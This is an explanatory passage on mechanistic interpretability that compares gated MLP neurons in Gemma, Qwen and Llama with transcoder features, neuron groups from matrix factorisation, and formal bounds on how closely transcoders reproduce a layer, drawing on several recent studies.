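Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons directly with learned sparse features, using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The neurons in all these models are gated and have two read directions, so the researchers first had to decide which single direction each neuron responds to.

Suppose the gate reading and the linear reading are both 3, so their product is 9 if we treat SiLU as the identity for large positive numbers. Raising both readings by 0.1 increases the product to 9.61, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it only to 8.99. The neuron is therefore sensitive to the sum of its read directions, g + u. If the linear reading is −3 instead, the product is −9, and its magnitude grows when the gate reading rises and the linear reading falls, so the neuron is sensitive to g − u.

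Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations that writes d and one for negative activations that writes −d. This works best when the two readings are about equal in size. To make the neurons as sparse as a transcoder, they keep only the 50 or so strongest on each token.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose read and write directions both have a cosine similarity with those of the same neuron above a threshold, set at either 0.6 or 0.7. Both thresholds are far above chance, since random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the 0.6 threshold, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations two-thirds of the way through the models, and over half in most transcoders. With the 0.7 threshold, averaged over the second half of each model, they accounted for 14% to 59%, and over half in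 7 of the 13 transcoders. Their share of the features was much smaller than their share of the activations, because they are active far more often than other features.

The remaining features look less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. In TopK transcoders, which keep only the k most active features on each token, about half or more of the recurring features were neuron features. Many others stayed close to their random starting directions.

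But this depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The JumpReLU version with about 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. Most of its recurring features therefore match no single neuron, and nobody has explained what they are. Most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU, so the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong.

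The comparison of slopes is clearer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of the whole transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the remaining features reached only 0.05. In the late layers, keeping the strongest neurons worked at least as well as the full transcoder. The study didn't test whether the transcoders predict the effect of larger interventions.

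### Addition as a test case

The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B allow a causal comparison between neurons and learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write into the same subspace as these neurons. The transcoder with about 131,000 features had the most, 87. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's write direction and the other 24 matched less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski then subtracted the features' contributions from the real layer's output.

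| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 24 weakly matched features | No noticeable change |
| 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons themselves | 23.6% |

They regard the 24 weakly matched features as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone has no effect. But removing them together with the other 63 lowers performance by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. Perhaps the model can add well with only part of the signal but fails once most of it is gone, in which case the 24 do carry some of it. The transcoder spreads the contribution of 28 neurons over 87 features, so here it makes the explanation longer.

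In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest line-position features in layer 20 also had tuning curves similar to that of a single neuron.

### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reproduce the layer's output more accurately than a sparse set of neurons does. Neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders only after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map on the neurons' combined output. They trained this map directly for accurate predictions, while a transcoder is normally trained only to copy the layer's output, so the comparison favours the neurons.

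Neurons and transcoder features differed most in detecting word pairs, such as "social security" or "prime factors". For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it in the first six layers, then checked whether the example that activated each most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with one training method and 2.6% with another, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

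A word pair is an AND of the previous word and the current one. Probes on eight neurons detected the pairs with an average AUC above 0.98, so the neurons carry the information jointly. This is expected if the layer computes these ANDs in superposition, and a list of single neurons would leave them out. On 113 more ordinary classification tasks, such as sentiment or language, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

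Transcoder features were also easier to interpret than neurons over their full range of activations. A language model saw examples for two units and had to say which unit a new example belonged to. With only the strongest examples, it did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features, but it did clearly worse on neurons when the examples included weaker activations. A tuning curve includes those weaker activations, so it is safe to interpret only on prompts of a single kind.

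A transcoder sometimes combines several neurons into one feature with a clearer meaning. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". One transcoder had a feature whose strongest activating examples were all "red", and its write direction was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' write directions (cosine similarity 0.85).

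### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such combinations directly. They record a layer's activations in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, defined by weights on a small share of the neurons. The entries of Y give the strength of each group on each token. They can't be negative, so the method, called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, builds up a token's activations only by adding groups.

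Suppose the group for "Monday" has weights (1, 1, 0) on three neurons and the group for "Tuesday" has weights (1, 0, 1). Activations of (2, 2, 0) then represent "Monday" with strength 2. The groups share the first neuron, and the second and third distinguish them. Shafran and colleagues report that real weekday groups have this structure, with a shared core of neurons and a few specific to each day.

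The tests used 100 to 400 groups of neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. A language model described the concept behind each group from the group's strongest tokens, then wrote sentences with and without that concept. More than 75% of the groups matched the activations on the concept sentences better than those on the neutral sentences, a share comparable to that of large public sparse autoencoders. The groups also steered text towards a concept better than the autoencoders did. Each group's write direction is a weighted sum of real neurons' write directions, so the method can't produce a direction that the layer lacks.

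### Formal bounds on the replacement

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how far a transcoder or sparse autoencoder can depart from the model it stands in for. They took a region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases and looked for the smallest δ that satisfies

|MLP(x) − TC(x)| ≤ δ

in every coordinate, for every x in the region, where TC is the transcoder. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on δ, and verification software gives a guaranteed upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input.

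The region also includes points between the paraphrases that may not correspond to any text, so the guaranteed bound may be too pessimistic for real prompts. A very small δ would show that the transcoder computes nearly the same function as the layer over the whole region, but not that individual features match anything in the layer.

They also compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing. In a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing one word to a synonym left an average overlap equivalent to about 14 or 15 of the 20, and rephrasing the whole sentence left 9 or 10. The model may cause part of this instability, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the one-word changes. Without the same measurement for the model's neurons, it is hard to tell how much of the change the transcoder adds.

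Ladner and Althoff reduced the upper bound by about 90% with training designed to do so, but for a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, not a transcoder. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

### Recovering a function from each kind of unit

Suppose again that a model stores a number n along one direction and treats values above 50 differently. A neuron's threshold follows from its weights, the model's activation function and the rest of the input. A researcher can test the fitted function by putting it back into the model. But the function may exist only in the sum of many neurons, as with the word pairs.

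A transcoder feature may have a simpler curve, but the curve's shape depends partly on the transcoder's own activation function. Here are two features that both become active above 50:

| n | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU feature that reads n − 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| JumpReLU feature that reads n/50, with threshold 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 |

The JumpReLU feature alone gives a nearly perfect step, while an ungated MLP would need two neurons with steep slopes. As with the break predictors in Haiku, a sharp threshold in such a feature is not evidence that the model has one. A TopK feature has no fixed threshold, because it can switch off when other features become stronger, even if n stays the same.

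In a gated model, reducing a neuron to a single read direction also hides the product of its two readings. If the gate reads a and the linear input reads b, the direction g + u reads a + b. This sum is 6 for the pairs (3, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 0), but the products are 9, 5 and 0. In Llama's split addition neurons, the two readings follow different numbers, and their product may create the wave in the sum. To recover that function, a researcher has to keep the two readings separate.

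Matrix factorisation groups neurons that are active on the same tokens. Each group keeps its neurons' real thresholds, so its output is a weighted sum of neuron functions. But the neurons that double an angle in modular addition work together because they are active at different angles, so the factorisation would probably split them into several groups.

Sparse features are still useful for finding the variable, as they were for the character count in Haiku. If a feature matches a neuron, the researcher can fit the function to the neuron instead. If it doesn't, the feature's curve is a hypothesis about the layer, which the researcher can test by changing n in the real model and measuring how the layer's output changes.
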